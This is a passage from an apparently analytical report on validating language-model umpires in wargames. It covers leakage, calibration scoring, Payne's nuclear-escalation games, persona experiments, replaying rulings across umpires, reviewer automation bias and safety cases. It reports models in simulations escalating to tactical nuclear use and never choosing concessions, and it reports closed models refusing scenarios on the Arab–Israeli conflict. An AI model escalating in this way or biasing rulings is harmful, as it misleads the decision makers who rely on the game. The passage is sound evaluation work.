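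The main weakness of checking rulings against history is leakage, which means that information about the answer has reached the model before the test, for example through accounts in its training text of how a crisis ended. If a designer describes a superpower that finds missiles on an island near its coast and blockades the island, the model will probably recognize the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, even if the countries are renamed. Good odds for the blockade may then reflect memory of the outcome rather than judgement.

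To guard against leakage, Li and colleagues replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with general descriptions. They also gave models the opening of a scenario and discarded the scenario if a model's continuation closely matched the historical record. In addition, they ran a statistical test for signs that a scenario had been in the training text. The test requires the probability that a model assigns to each fragment of text, so they could run it only on open models.

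One of their results suggests that hiding the names did not fully work. The closed models refused every scenario linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario from post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence was similar. Li and colleagues attribute this to company policies on sensitive current politics, but such policies could hardly apply to an anonymized scenario unless the conflict was still recognizable from the text.

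Imanov and colleagues also had their model play the enemy in 50 historical scenarios and measured how closely its actions matched the real enemy's. The average similarity was 0.85 out of 1, with 0.91 for the Iraq insurgency and 0.79 for the 1991 Gulf War. This tests a player's choices rather than an umpire's rulings, and a model trained on accounts of these wars could score well by recalling them.

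A designer can look for leakage in three ways:

- Ask the model which real event the description resembles, in a separate session, and set aside the cases it identifies. Failing to name the event doesn't prove that the model has no memory of it.
- Change a fact that ought to change the result. If the blockading navy now has only three ships, the odds should fall. An umpire that stays at 90 per cent is probably recalling the ending.
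- Use cases that ended after the developer collected the training text, and switch off web search. There will be few such cases, and each new model makes some of them useless.

The person who writes the case can also leak the outcome. A writer who knows that the talks failed will tend to mention the quarrel that preceded them. It is better for someone who doesn't know the result to write the description from documents that predate the decision. Even then, history books may favour crises that escalated, as training text seems to, so an umpire whose rulings match them may still predict escalation too often.

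### Comparing with a simulation

When physics decides the outcome, the designer can run a simulation many times and compare the share of successes with the umpire's odds. Suppose Blue's frigate reaches the port before the seized ship in 130 of 200 runs, or 65 per cent, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If the umpire gave the frigate a 40 per cent chance, it either assumed a different speed, distance or weather from those in the simulation, or reached different odds from the same assumptions.

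This check is easy to repeat and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the individual move. But the simulation's results depend on its data, and if a designer gives the simulation and the umpire the same wrong speed, their results will agree despite the error. Military simulations also cover some kinds of action much better than others. At the forum that Burns and colleagues describe, Charles Starkey presented a way to use STORM, a model of whole campaigns, to resolve ground, air and naval combat. Participants found it much harder to model how surveillance, or hiding from it, affects the forces in a game.

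Passing this test doesn't show that an umpire can rule well on other moves. A model that gives good odds for a race between two ships may give useless rulings about the minister.

### Scoring the odds on real questions

Forecasting questions avoid leakage if the umpire answers them before anyone knows the result. They test calibration, which is how closely the stated odds match how often events happen. If an umpire is well calibrated, events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

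A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score. For each question, it takes the difference between the stated probability *p* and the result *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It squares these differences and averages them:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)².

A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

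The table shows three invented umpires that answered the same 20 questions, of which eight came true.

| Umpire | Odds for ten questions, of which seven came true | Odds for ten questions, of which one came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 0.15 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 0.17 |

Umpire A is perfectly calibrated, since 40 per cent of the 20 events happened, but its odds don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Umpire B is calibrated and its odds do separate them. Umpire C is overconfident about the first ten events but still scores better than A. A good Brier score therefore doesn't prove that an umpire is calibrated. To check that, the designer also has to group the events by their stated odds and count how many in each group happened.

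Imanov and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.176 for their planning model, against 0.203 for human experts and 0.287 for GPT-4. A score below 0.25 doesn't guarantee good calibration, as the example of umpire C shows, though they describe such scores as well calibrated. Leakage is also likely, because the questions cover decisions made between 1945 and 2020 and the training material runs to 2026. The questions have recorded results to score against, so they aren't true counterfactuals, although the researchers call them "historical counterfactuals".

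These figures don't show how well models could forecast in 2026. The other models in the comparison, GPT-4 and Claude 2, date from 2023, and nobody can tell how much of the new model's advantage came from having the answers in its training data. A designer needs scores for the current model on questions whose outcomes were unknown when it answered.

A designer can run a small test of this kind while preparing a game. The designer collects perhaps 200 questions that resemble the game's subject and will resolve within a few months, such as whether a government will release a detained ship by a given date. The umpire gives a probability for each in the same harness that will run the game, and the designer stores the answers until the results are in. A set of 200 questions gives only a rough picture. If the umpire puts the odds at about 70 per cent for 50 of them, the margin of error on the share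 that resolve yes is about 13 percentage points either way.

Skill at forecasting real events may not carry over to an invented crisis. Forecasters of real events often have news reports, records of similar events and other people's forecasts, while a wargame umpire may have only three paragraphs about a fictional country. For many short-term questions, the safest forecast is that nothing will change, but wargames usually begin after something has changed. Rulings are also conditional. An umpire may have to predict what would happen if Blue made a certain offer, and that prediction can't be checked against real events if nobody ever makes the offer.

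Downes-Martin expects the usual ways of umpiring to fail on unfamiliar problems, and these are also the problems for which a designer will find the fewest good test questions. A bad forecasting score is therefore more informative than a good one, because an umpire that is badly overconfident when it has plenty of evidence is unlikely to improve on unfamiliar problems, where it has hardly any.

### Agreement is not accuracy

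Two umpires can agree because they are both right or because they share a mistake. Epstein gives an example from a separate test of AI systems on Australian clinical policy. Eight systems gave the same wrong answer to a question, and an AI system checking the answer key also gave that answer, contradicting the official source. The error could be found because there was an official source to consult. An invented crisis has no such source, so nine matching answers would look like strong confirmation.

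Experts can share a mistake in the same way. If the ministry's three best diplomats all learned from cases where quiet offers worked, they may overrate Blue's private offer as the model does. The blind comparison will then show close agreement, and a ministry that already favours quiet diplomacy will have little reason to question that agreement.

Downes-Martin and colleagues, a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, list four conditions for a valid wargame: the sponsor's objectives suit a game and shape its design, the players follow that design, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. They call these necessary but not sufficient. A game could meet all four even if the umpire's odds were badly wrong.

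The group hypothesized that the opposite of a valid game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". It proposed this for studying games designed to mislead, but a game can also fit the description unintentionally when the model, the experts and the sponsor all make the same mistake.

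## Telling the players' behaviour from the umpire's

Suppose the seized-ship game ends in a naval battle in 14 of 20 runs. The ministry can't tell why from that number alone. The model playing Blue may be reckless, or it may have attacked because its instructions were to recover the ship whatever the consequences, or because most of the options on its menu were military. Or the umpire may have let every quiet offer fail and every boarding party succeed, so that only force worked.

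An umpire can push a game towards war by giving force better odds than restraint. It can also describe a routine patrol as a threat, so that the other side reacts to the description, or add a riot or a stray missile that no player ordered. Riedl and Matlin (2026) treat escalation through adjudication as a separate category. A scoring formula can have the same effect, so the cause need not be a hostile umpire or even a language model.

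### The dispute over escalation

The dispute centres on an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

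Panda and Reddie blame the training text, which they say contains too little about de-escalation. They add that strategists prize victory in their writing on nuclear war, and suggest that they write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the study by Rivera and colleagues, also suspects the training text. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, her team thinks the text contains too few accounts of crises that ended peacefully. But she also said of the models' trouble with de-escalation, "We don't really know why that is."

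Payne suggests that training on people's ratings gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint, which a deadline could overcome. Panda and Reddie also misreport this as nearly the opposite hypothesis, that such training makes models more inclined to escalate.

In a September 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, League and Dawson propose a different cause. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute and write their own moves. In the first version, the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but found a way out of the crisis. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, they explicitly told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

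League and Dawson tentatively suggest that the game's objectives, rather than the models' disposition, cause escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since they had no set goals and used free-form moves. They say they do not know which of these differences mattered.

Their caution is justified. If they had run each version three times, and all three games with an objective had gone nuclear while none of the three without one had, chance alone would produce a split that clean, in either direction, one time in ten. The two explanations are also compatible. An instruction to settle a border dispute on favourable terms doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so the choice to use them comes at least partly from the model.

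The two sets of games also differ in a third way. Payne's software needs a number for every action, and a free-form move doesn't have one. A person or a program has to rule on the move or convert it into a number first, so changing the format also changed how consequences were decided.

### How Payne's formula rewards escalation

Software, not a language model, umpired Payne's games. It gave each action a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The player whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap. A player who led by 5 points of territory won the game.

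Suppose Blue proposes a ceasefire, valued at −15, while Red imposes limited sanctions, valued at 20. The gap is 35, and Red gains territory. If Blue had sent a formal protest, valued at 3, the gap would have been 17 and Red would have gained about half as much. Whoever wrote this formula decided in advance that pressure works and that concessions lose territory. Territory stands for every kind of advantage, and one side's gain is always the other's loss, so no agreement can leave both sides better off.

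The players saw descriptions of the options but not their values. They could still learn which kinds of action gained territory, because they saw every earlier action and its result. Payne offers two possible reasons why no model ever made a concession. Training may have taught models to escalate but not to give in, or they may regard any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler possible reason is that, under the game's formula, a concession loses territory and brings little in return beyond lighter losses in combat.

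The scenarios also contain rulings on the players' moves. In one about alliances, the players read that backing down "will be interpreted as strategic weakness", which settles the result of a conciliatory move before anyone makes it. In another, they read that a nuclear attack is imminent and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". Each game also had a designated aggressor. Claude cited that role, and being told that the opportunity might not come again, as its reasons for threatening a strategic nuclear strike.

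The rules also make a threat against the enemy's cities count for much less until one of the players has used a tactical nuclear weapon. After that it counts in full, so using a weapon makes later threats more valuable. Payne concludes that nuclear superiority gave no leverage to a player who was unwilling to use it, but the rules build in part of that conclusion.

The other rule simulates accidents. When a player chooses a nuclear-level action, even a signal, the software has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher, never a lower one. Players reached strategic nuclear war three times in the tournament. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step and the accident rule raised it to strategic nuclear war. In the third, Gemini chose it deliberately.

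The 95 per cent figure depends on how the scale classifies actions. It covers games with an action valued at 450, a tactical nuclear strike, or higher. But the options at 850 and 950 are threats and preparations for a strike, so the figure may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. The correction is probably small. Payne mentions three occasions on which a player made such a threat without the full consequences of nuclear war. Even if these came from three different games without any nuclear use, 17 of the 21 games would remain, or 81 per cent.

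On the same scale, League and Dawson's results look a little closer to Payne's. Their first version counts as a crisis that the players defused, but Payne would class its nuclear demonstrations as nuclear signalling, which at least one side used in all his games.

The players may still have mattered. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Both games used the same formula and scenario, so the difference came from the players or from chance. With only one game per pairing, it is hard to say how much was chance.

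GPT-5.2 also behaved differently across scenarios, crossing the 450 mark in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. This supports the idea that goals matter, but Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

A fixed formula therefore allows a fair comparison between players under that formula. It can't show how often the same models would use nuclear weapons if the rules punished nuclear use, for example by making allies desert the attacker. Payne has published the code, so other researchers could change the formula and run the games again.

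### Hawks, doves and the story of the year

A nuclear strike in Payne's games is normally a player's choice, but in Snow Globe the umpire narrates any war, which makes the experiment with hawks and doves harder to interpret. Azuristan's president had instructions either to avoid war at all costs and preserve the country's sovereignty if possible (the dove), or to preserve sovereignty "even if it requires starting a war" (the hawk). Crimsonia's premier had similar instructions about uniting the Crimsonian people.

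The table repeats the counts from *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* and adds a confidence interval for each.

| Azuristan | Crimsonia | Runs with armed conflict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 | 1 to 24% |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 | 8 to 42% |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 | 48 to 85% |

The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance. If turning Crimsonia's dove into a hawk had no effect, chance alone would decide how the five conflicts in the 40 runs were split between the first two rows. A split at least as uneven as 1 and 4 would then occur 34 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The figure is about 0.004 per cent for 1 and 14, and about 0.4 per cent for 4 and 14.

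The experiment therefore shows that two hawks ended up at war more often than the other pairs, but not that a single hawk made war more likely. Detecting a rise from 5 to 20 per cent would take about 72 runs of each pairing, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Hogan and Brennen didn't test a hawk in Azuristan against a dove in Crimsonia, so the increase in the last row may require two hawks, or only a hawk in the country that stands to lose a province.

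Even the clear result doesn't show what the leaders did, because each run was a single move covering a whole year. Each leader's model wrote one plan and then took no further part in the game. If riots broke out in March and troops crossed the border in June, the umpire had decided both events and how the two leaders responded to the riots.

How much this matters depends on the plans. If a hawk orders an invasion, the umpire has little choice about whether there is a war, but plans often contain conditions that the umpire must judge. In the sample game, Azuristan's dove offers further concessions "if all else fails", and the umpire has to decide whether all else has failed. A hawk might write that the army will act if talks break down, which leaves the umpire to decide whether they do. Aggressive wording elsewhere in the plan may make a breakdown seem like the natural next event.

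The personas' effect on the number of wars thus comes partly from changes in the plans and partly from how the umpire reads them, and the published counts can't separate the two. Hogan and Brennen also give no rule for what counts as armed conflict, so whoever read the stories may have had to decide whether, say, an exchange of fire at a border post was enough.

A researcher who repeated the experiment could learn more from the same 60 runs. Readers who don't know the personas or the outcomes could first label each pair of plans as ordering an attack, threatening one under some condition, or neither. Suppose eight of the 14 wars between hawks followed a direct order and six followed a conditional threat. The players' behaviour would explain most of the eight, while the other six would depend heavily on whether the umpire judged the conditions met. Other umpires could then rule on the same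 plans.

### Counting the rulings behind a finding

Some findings depend more on the umpire's rulings than others. In the persona experiment, each run has only one ruling, and it decides whether there is a war. In Payne's games, the players choose nuclear strikes themselves, so the share of games with nuclear use depends much less directly on rulings. The formula still affects that share through accidents and through what players learn from earlier turns.

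Most games fall in between. Epstein counted the rulings that four published findings of the Hugging Face exercise depended on, then checked whether each finding held under a different umpire. Two of the findings depend on a resource reaching a threshold, so they depend on every ruling that could add to or subtract from that resource. The other two depend on the success of one particular move.

Epstein took the new rulings from each replay, applied the effects that the script assigns to each success, and recalculated the findings. Epstein first checked that this method could reproduce every resource level and finding in the nine original games from the logs alone. A designer who copies the analysis should include this check, because a bookkeeping mistake could look like an effect of the umpire.

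The table shows how many of the nine games produced each finding under the rulebook, and how many other umpires gave a different number. An umpire here is a model or panel with a particular method and harness. Epstein ran four of the six a second time, and the last column shows how many of those four gave a different number from their first run.

| Finding | Load-bearing rulings | Games under the rulebook | Umpires with a different count | Repeats with a different count |
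|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actors adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| The laboratory opens part of the incident to outside investigators | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| The next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| The investigators name a weakness in their own evidence | 11 | 8 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 |

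The finding about a release condition held in all nine games on every umpire's first run, and failed in only one repeat, in a single game. The finding about the next generation of agents was far less stable. On the first runs, every change made it more common, and the panel found it in all nine games. When the same umpires ruled again, the count rose for one and fell for three, so part of the models' apparent generosity on this move, compared with the rulebook, was noise.

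The totals understate the instability, as they did for individual moves. When Gemini repeated its rulings under the free method, three of the four counts each fell by one, but comparing the runs game by game shows five differences, two of which cancelled out in the totals.

The ruling counts are totals for all nine games, so the finding that rests on 190 rulings depends on about 21 in a typical game, and the one that rests on 15 depends on one or two. If a finding depends on a single ruling and the umpire changes 15 per cent of outcomes at random, the finding will change about 15 per cent of the time.

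With 21 rulings, some of the changes cancel out. Suppose each success adds one point to a resource, and each outcome has a 10 per cent chance of changing in a second run, equally often in either direction. About two outcomes will change in a typical game, but the total will usually move by only one or two points. A game that passed the threshold by five points would probably still pass, but one that passed by a single point might not. An umpire that consistently favours one side is more likely to change the result, because its changes don't cancel.

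The number of rulings a finding rests on doesn't fully predict how often it changes under other umpires. The finding that rests on 11 rulings changed under fewer umpires than the one that rests on 15, perhaps because the odds for its key move put the roll far from the threshold between success and failure. Epstein offers the rule only as a hypothesis drawn from four findings.

The count is still easy to make, and it is useful even before anyone debates the umpire's quality. If every war in the seized-ship game follows from the ruling on Blue's private offer, the ministry should have experts examine that ruling before drawing any conclusion about Blue.

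### Holding the moves fixed

To separate the causes of escalation, the designer has to change one at a time. The umpire is the easiest to change first, because the logs already contain the moves.

Several umpires rule on the same moves with the same dice rolls, as in Epstein's replay. One of them should be a rulebook, which serves as a control. The designer sorts the moves into forceful and conciliatory ones, without looking at the rulings, and compares the average implied probability for each kind. These results are invented:

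| Umpire | Forceful moves | Conciliatory moves | Advantage of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Model B | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Rulebook | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Model A gives players a strong reason to use force. However, its odds average 50 per cent over equal numbers of both kinds of move, the same as the rulebook's, so a designer who checked only the average would see no problem.

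Epstein's data give a reason to look at particular kinds of move. In a comparison of two models and two methods, the move accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in implied probability, the model for 1 per cent, the method for 0.2 per cent, and combinations of model and method for 5.6 per cent. The remaining 59 per cent was specific to individual rulings. Part of that is noise, but some may reflect how an umpire consistently judges certain moves, which an overall average would hide.

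When umpires write stories, the designer also needs to compare their descriptions of events. Readers can rate how threatening each description makes the other side seem, without knowing which umpire wrote it. In a sample turn from Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 justified building up its forces on the grounds that another nation's assault had destabilized the region. The assault was a player's move, but whether it destabilized the region is a judgement about consequences, and the world model's summary could make a player more or less likely to reach that judgement.

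Any difference between umpires has to exceed what their noise floors would produce. Even then, this step can't show which umpire is right, because force may have been the better choice in those situations. A constant rulebook can also be biased, as Payne's formula shows. Epstein's rulebook relies on the players' own odds, so it would favour attacks by overconfident players. Two rulebooks with opposite assumptions are therefore a better control than one.

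Fixed moves also can't show how the players would have reacted to different rulings. To measure that, the designer can stop a game just after Blue's private offer and continue it from two accounts, one in which the offer succeeds and one in which it fails. Blue's model then writes its next move many times from each account. If it uses force in 10 per cent of its moves after a success and 60 per cent after a failure, the ruling has a large effect on Blue's behaviour. This measures the effect over only one turn, and it may grow or fade later.

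### Holding the umpire fixed

Next, the designer plays whole games with different players while keeping the umpire, its prompt and its harness the same. The designer should change only one thing about the players at a time, such as their model, their objective or the format of their moves.

The format is the hardest to isolate because a menu usually comes with its own scoring rules. The designer can avoid this by sending the text of the chosen option to the same umpire that rules on free-form moves. Four versions of the game, with and without an objective and with and without a menu, would then test both differences that League and Dawson identify. The menu should also include options like a handover in a neutral port. Otherwise, the test can't distinguish the effect of having a menu from the effect of the options on it.

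The first turn is especially informative because no earlier ruling can have caused a player's move. If Blue attacks at once, the scenario or the instructions could still have caused the attack, and first moves don't show how a player behaves after its offers have failed.

Playing whole games under one umpire shows how the players differ under that umpire, but not how much they would escalate under another. A preference of the umpire can also look like a trait of the players. If the umpire favours moves from its own model family, which the grid described earlier can detect, a player from that family may seem calmer only because its peaceful offers succeed more often.

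The designer therefore has to combine the two steps by playing each version of the game under each umpire. The table shows invented results for two versions of Red's instructions, given as the percentage of games that end in a battle.

| Umpire | No set objective | Told to settle the dispute on its own terms | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
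| Rulebook | 15% | 40% | 25 points |

The objective makes battles more common under every umpire, so this game would give League and Dawson's explanation good support. But the increase is about twice as large under model A. If the ministry had used only that umpire, it would have blamed the objective, or the model playing Red, for the extra escalation that appears only when model A makes the rulings. Without an objective, models A and B look identical because players rarely try force, so rewarding it makes little difference.

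For the same reason, the 60 points don't divide into fixed shares for the players and the umpire. The players' aggressive moves and the umpire's generous rulings on those moves together produce the extra battles.

The designer needs about 55 games in each of the six cells, or 330 in all, to detect a gap as large as that between the increases under models A and B. Running that many games is feasible when models play every side. With human players, the designer would have to settle for having several umpires rule on the logged moves and playing a few continuations from the most important rulings.

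Even the full experiment can't test Panda and Reddie's explanation directly, because the same training text shapes all of a model's behaviour, whether it plays or umpires. Comparing models from different developers doesn't isolate the effect of the text either, since the models also differ in size and later training. A cleaner test would train one copy of a model further on accounts of crises that ended quietly and another copy on an equal amount of unrelated text, then have both play the same games under the same rulebook. A difference between them would show only that such text can change a player's behaviour, not that a shortage of it caused the escalation in Payne's games.

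## Deciding who makes the final ruling and what to report

A ministry that knows which rulings its findings depend on still has to decide who makes those rulings. It can leave them to the model, give a person the final say, or divide the rulings between the two. It also has to tell readers enough about the arrangement for them to judge the results.

### Who rules in current games

The Army War College reserves the most important rulings for people. In its exercise on an invasion of Taiwan, students end each turn by briefing the faculty for half an hour and handing in a plan, usually five to ten pages long. The faculty decide the outcome of each major battle, then the model looks up the forces in the game's handbook and estimates their losses. After one turn, it put the attackers' losses in a failed landing at about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades. This figure is only the model's estimate,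 added to a result the faculty had chosen, but it could be mistaken for the output of a combat simulation.

The faculty also changed some outcomes on purpose, for example to make students spend resources on recovering a disabled ship. They judged the trial a success and want a game that works for 400 students in 24 seminars. The government's software kept freezing and losing information, so they switched to commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often on instructors' own subscriptions. So far, the seminars have apparently used different models as umpires. This hardly matters for a lesson, but differences in results between seminars could come from the models as well as the students.

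The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a three-phase experiment, held on 28 November 2025, with a wargame called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. First, AI played an entire game without people. Its story held together, but it made critical mistakes in procedure. People then played alongside the AI, which explained rules and helped with rulings. It taught the game well but applied the rules inaccurately. In the last phase, the designers gave it the rules in a structured format, and it followed them much better and ruled more clearly. The Centre gives no error rates, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, since this phase followed the other two. Still, the first phase shows the risk of judging an umpire by how well its account of the game reads.

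Wargaming Weekly describes a game about a zombie outbreak that a model umpired on the Providence platform. The article's author had played the same scenario before with a human umpire and, as guest referee, Max Brooks, who wrote the novel it is based on. This time he came second, and the model did not approve everything he tried. After he tied a $3 trillion stimulus to federal control of the states, he read in a headline that the plan "Faces Turbulence". A player can learn from a headline like that that something went wrong, but not what the odds were or which part of the plan was weak.

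He and the player running Russia spent two turns negotiating over a joint research facility and could not agree on whether its scientists might travel freely. The two regional organizations that joined his taskforces had no player controlling them, and each agreed within one turn. That may be a coincidence, but an umpire that speaks for every character without a player decides what those characters want as well as what happens to them. A designer who doubts the umpire's judgement can have a person play the most important of those characters.

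### Speed, repetition and written reasons

According to Epstein's summary of the German armed forces' wargaming handbook, umpires should rule quickly and consistently and communicate their rulings openly, so that players keep confidence in the game. Supporters of language-model umpires can claim some advantage in speed, consistency and openness.

Speed is the easiest benefit to show. According to Small Wars Journal, AI cut adjudication time in a series of US Air Force exercises from hours to minutes. The time a designer saves depends on how much checking remains. At the Army War College, one instructor briefed the main results immediately, but the detailed report took another 30 to 60 minutes.

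The more important advantage for research is that a language model can umpire the same game many times. Finding out which of two plans works better can take hundreds of games, too many for a team of human umpires to rule on.

A model can also write down a reason for every ruling, which few human umpires have time to do. However, it can write a fluent reason for a bad ruling, and the reason it gives may not be what produced the odds. A designer can test this by changing the fact the reason relies on. If the umpire gives Blue's private offer good odds and cites two such deals the minister has made before, the odds should fall when the designer deletes those deals from the scenario. If they stay the same, the stated reason had little to do with the ruling.

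In an essay for War on the Rocks, staff of the U.S. Naval War College responded to critics who wanted them to modernize, which many people take to mean computerizing tasks such as adjudication. The staff agreed that technology brings many benefits but argued that more of it does not necessarily make a game more rigorous. The college still honoured two students in June 2026 who had spent more than 300 hours coding an AI tool to enhance wargames and help assess combat.

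### When people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without properly looking for evidence against it. A 2026 War on the Rocks essay on military operations calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. People are still present, but only to confirm that the system has done the evaluation. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. It also argues that requiring human control can add to the mental load on people under stress.

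The problem both essays describe also applies to umpiring, though neither essay is about it. A careful reviewer who spends two minutes on each ruling needs 84 minutes for a game of 42 rulings, and 420 hours for 300 games. If a ministry promises human review of every ruling in a study of that size, the reviewers will probably approve rulings without checking them.

The ministry can test its reviewers by, for example, slipping 20 clearly wrong rulings into a batch of 200 and counting how many each reviewer catches. Someone who catches 12 has missed two in five, and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Reviewers are also less likely to follow the model if they write down their own odds before they see the model's. This takes longer, so it is more realistic to do it for a random sample of rulings, plus all those that decide a main finding, than for every ruling.

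### What the table loses

In a matrix game with human umpires, players argue in front of each other about why a move would work. They often come for this argument, because it exposes unstated assumptions. A player who sends text to a model and gets back a verdict misses that discussion, even if the verdict is correct.

Drinkall reports a hypothesis by Emery (2021) that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames are more likely to escalate, including to nuclear use, because they hide the ethical consequences of conflict. Emery thinks players develop empathy when a realistic game makes them feel the weight of their decisions. This argument is stronger against a table of scores than against a language model, which can describe the families of a drowned crew in as much detail as the designer wants. But it does apply to games in which models play every side and nobody reads the descriptions.

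Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever run a matrix game the way an expert does. Cohen argues that people have grudges and preferences, forget things, and want to survive, while a model works towards the goal it has been set. Cohen adds that good designers study how players decide more than how a game ends, and asks whether a model could be trusted with a secret.

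Most of these objections concern players. A grudge makes a human player realistic, but an umpire should be fair and remember what was promised last turn. The objections matter more when the umpire has to speak for a minister no one is playing, because the minister's pride and bad memory may decide the answer. Cohen also writes, referring to the NATO experiment, that models overemphasize the gap between theory and practice, but the centre's news release reports no such finding.

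In a related argument, Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games without people as wargaming, since wargaming is a method for studying how humans think and these games are a way to search for the best response within a set of options. League and Dawson want AI players because governments will increasingly use AI in national-security decisions, and researchers need to find out how those systems behave in a crisis. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody presents a result about models as a result about people.

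### The demand for a safety case

In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Riedl and Matlin (2026) go further than the other critics and argue that no wargame that relies on language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. Their main reason is that the model's words determine both what an actor attempts and what then becomes true in the game. For now, they would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions.

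A safety case is a written argument, used in industries such as nuclear power and rail, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For the seized-ship game, it would begin with a narrow claim, such as "these games are good enough to choose which two of five plans our staff should study further", and rule out other uses, such as reporting the probability that the minister will accept. It would present the evidence, list the remaining doubts, and name the changes that would invalidate the argument, such as a new version of the model. A safety case is auditable if an outsider with access to the logs can check all of this.

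The case would also have to address the five ways Riedl and Matlin expect such games to fail. The names in this table are theirs, but the explanations and evidence are one plausible reading.

| Failure | Likely meaning | Evidence the ministry could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A choice that people have already made comes back as the game's finding | A dated record of the question, every version of the prompt, and every run, including those the team threw away |
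| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can work out why a move succeeded | Logged odds, reasons and rolls, from which an outsider reconstructs a sample of outcomes |
| Role collapse | Models in different roles stop acting as separate parties | A check that each side uses only its own information and pursues its own aims |
| Escalation through adjudication | Rulings push the game towards war | Other umpires' rulings on the same moves |
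| Failure of strategic imagination | The game leaves out moves or reactions that matter | A list of possibilities that experts wrote beforehand, compared with what the games produced |

Decision laundering means presenting someone's existing opinion as a research result, which hides where it came from. Suppose a senior official already prefers making a private offer to Red. An assistant writes in the scenario that Red's foreign minister "is looking for a way out", so the umpire reasonably gives the offer good odds. After 300 games, the report lists quiet diplomacy as the best-performing option. This can happen without anyone lying, and it lets the official blame the game if the policy fails.

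A team that tries three umpires and reports the one whose results it likes presents its own preference as a finding. Good rulings don't prevent this, because the preference enters through the scenario or the choice of runs. The team can make this harder by settling the scenario, the umpire and the main comparison before the first game, and by having somebody who favours a different plan review the scenario.

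Riedl and Matlin warn that a wargame used as a stress test is not a safety case. A single bad game proves that the system can fail, but good games are much weaker evidence that it is safe. If a certain failure occurs in 3 per cent of games, 100 games still have about a 5 per cent chance of missing it (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), even if the real crisis resembles the tests.

A stricter rule for models than for human umpires has some justification, because a fault in one model can affect hundreds of games at once. One could object that games with human umpires have informed policy for two centuries without a safety case, and that few would pass one, but that may be a reason to require more of human games too. A ban on all influence on policy would be hard to apply, since an official who has watched a game can't forget it. Requiring a safety case makes most sense when somebody intends to cite the game's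 results as a reason for a decision.

### Matching the umpire's authority to the purpose

How much authority the model should have depends on what the organization wants from the game.

| Purpose | What the model may decide | Checks it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Minor results and the written reports, while the instructor decides results that carry the lesson | The instructor reads reports before students do and discusses doubtful rulings afterwards |
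| Exploring a problem | Nearly everything, including surprises | Experts remove impossible events, and a second model or prompt widens the range |
| Testing a hypothesis | Every ruling during the games, within limits fixed beforehand | Repeats, control games, a second umpire, and expert review of the decisive rulings |
| Evaluating AI players | Only what software can't check | An umpire from an unrelated model family, and proof that other strategies could have succeeded |

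Accurate odds matter less in teaching than one might expect. Epstein, who co-authored a study that asked 16 specialists what makes a good crisis exercise, reports that they put clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing first and declined to call realism essential. But students can learn the wrong lesson from a wrong ruling, and they all need the same umpire if the instructor grades them on results.

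The model can have the most freedom in an exploratory game, because nobody will count the outcomes. Tight control may even do harm. Epstein expects that a more detailed marking scheme would make judges agree more often but miss more good behaviour that the scheme doesn't list. Nobody has tested this on wargames, but if it holds there, a strict umpire would reject the unusual plans that the designer hoped to see.

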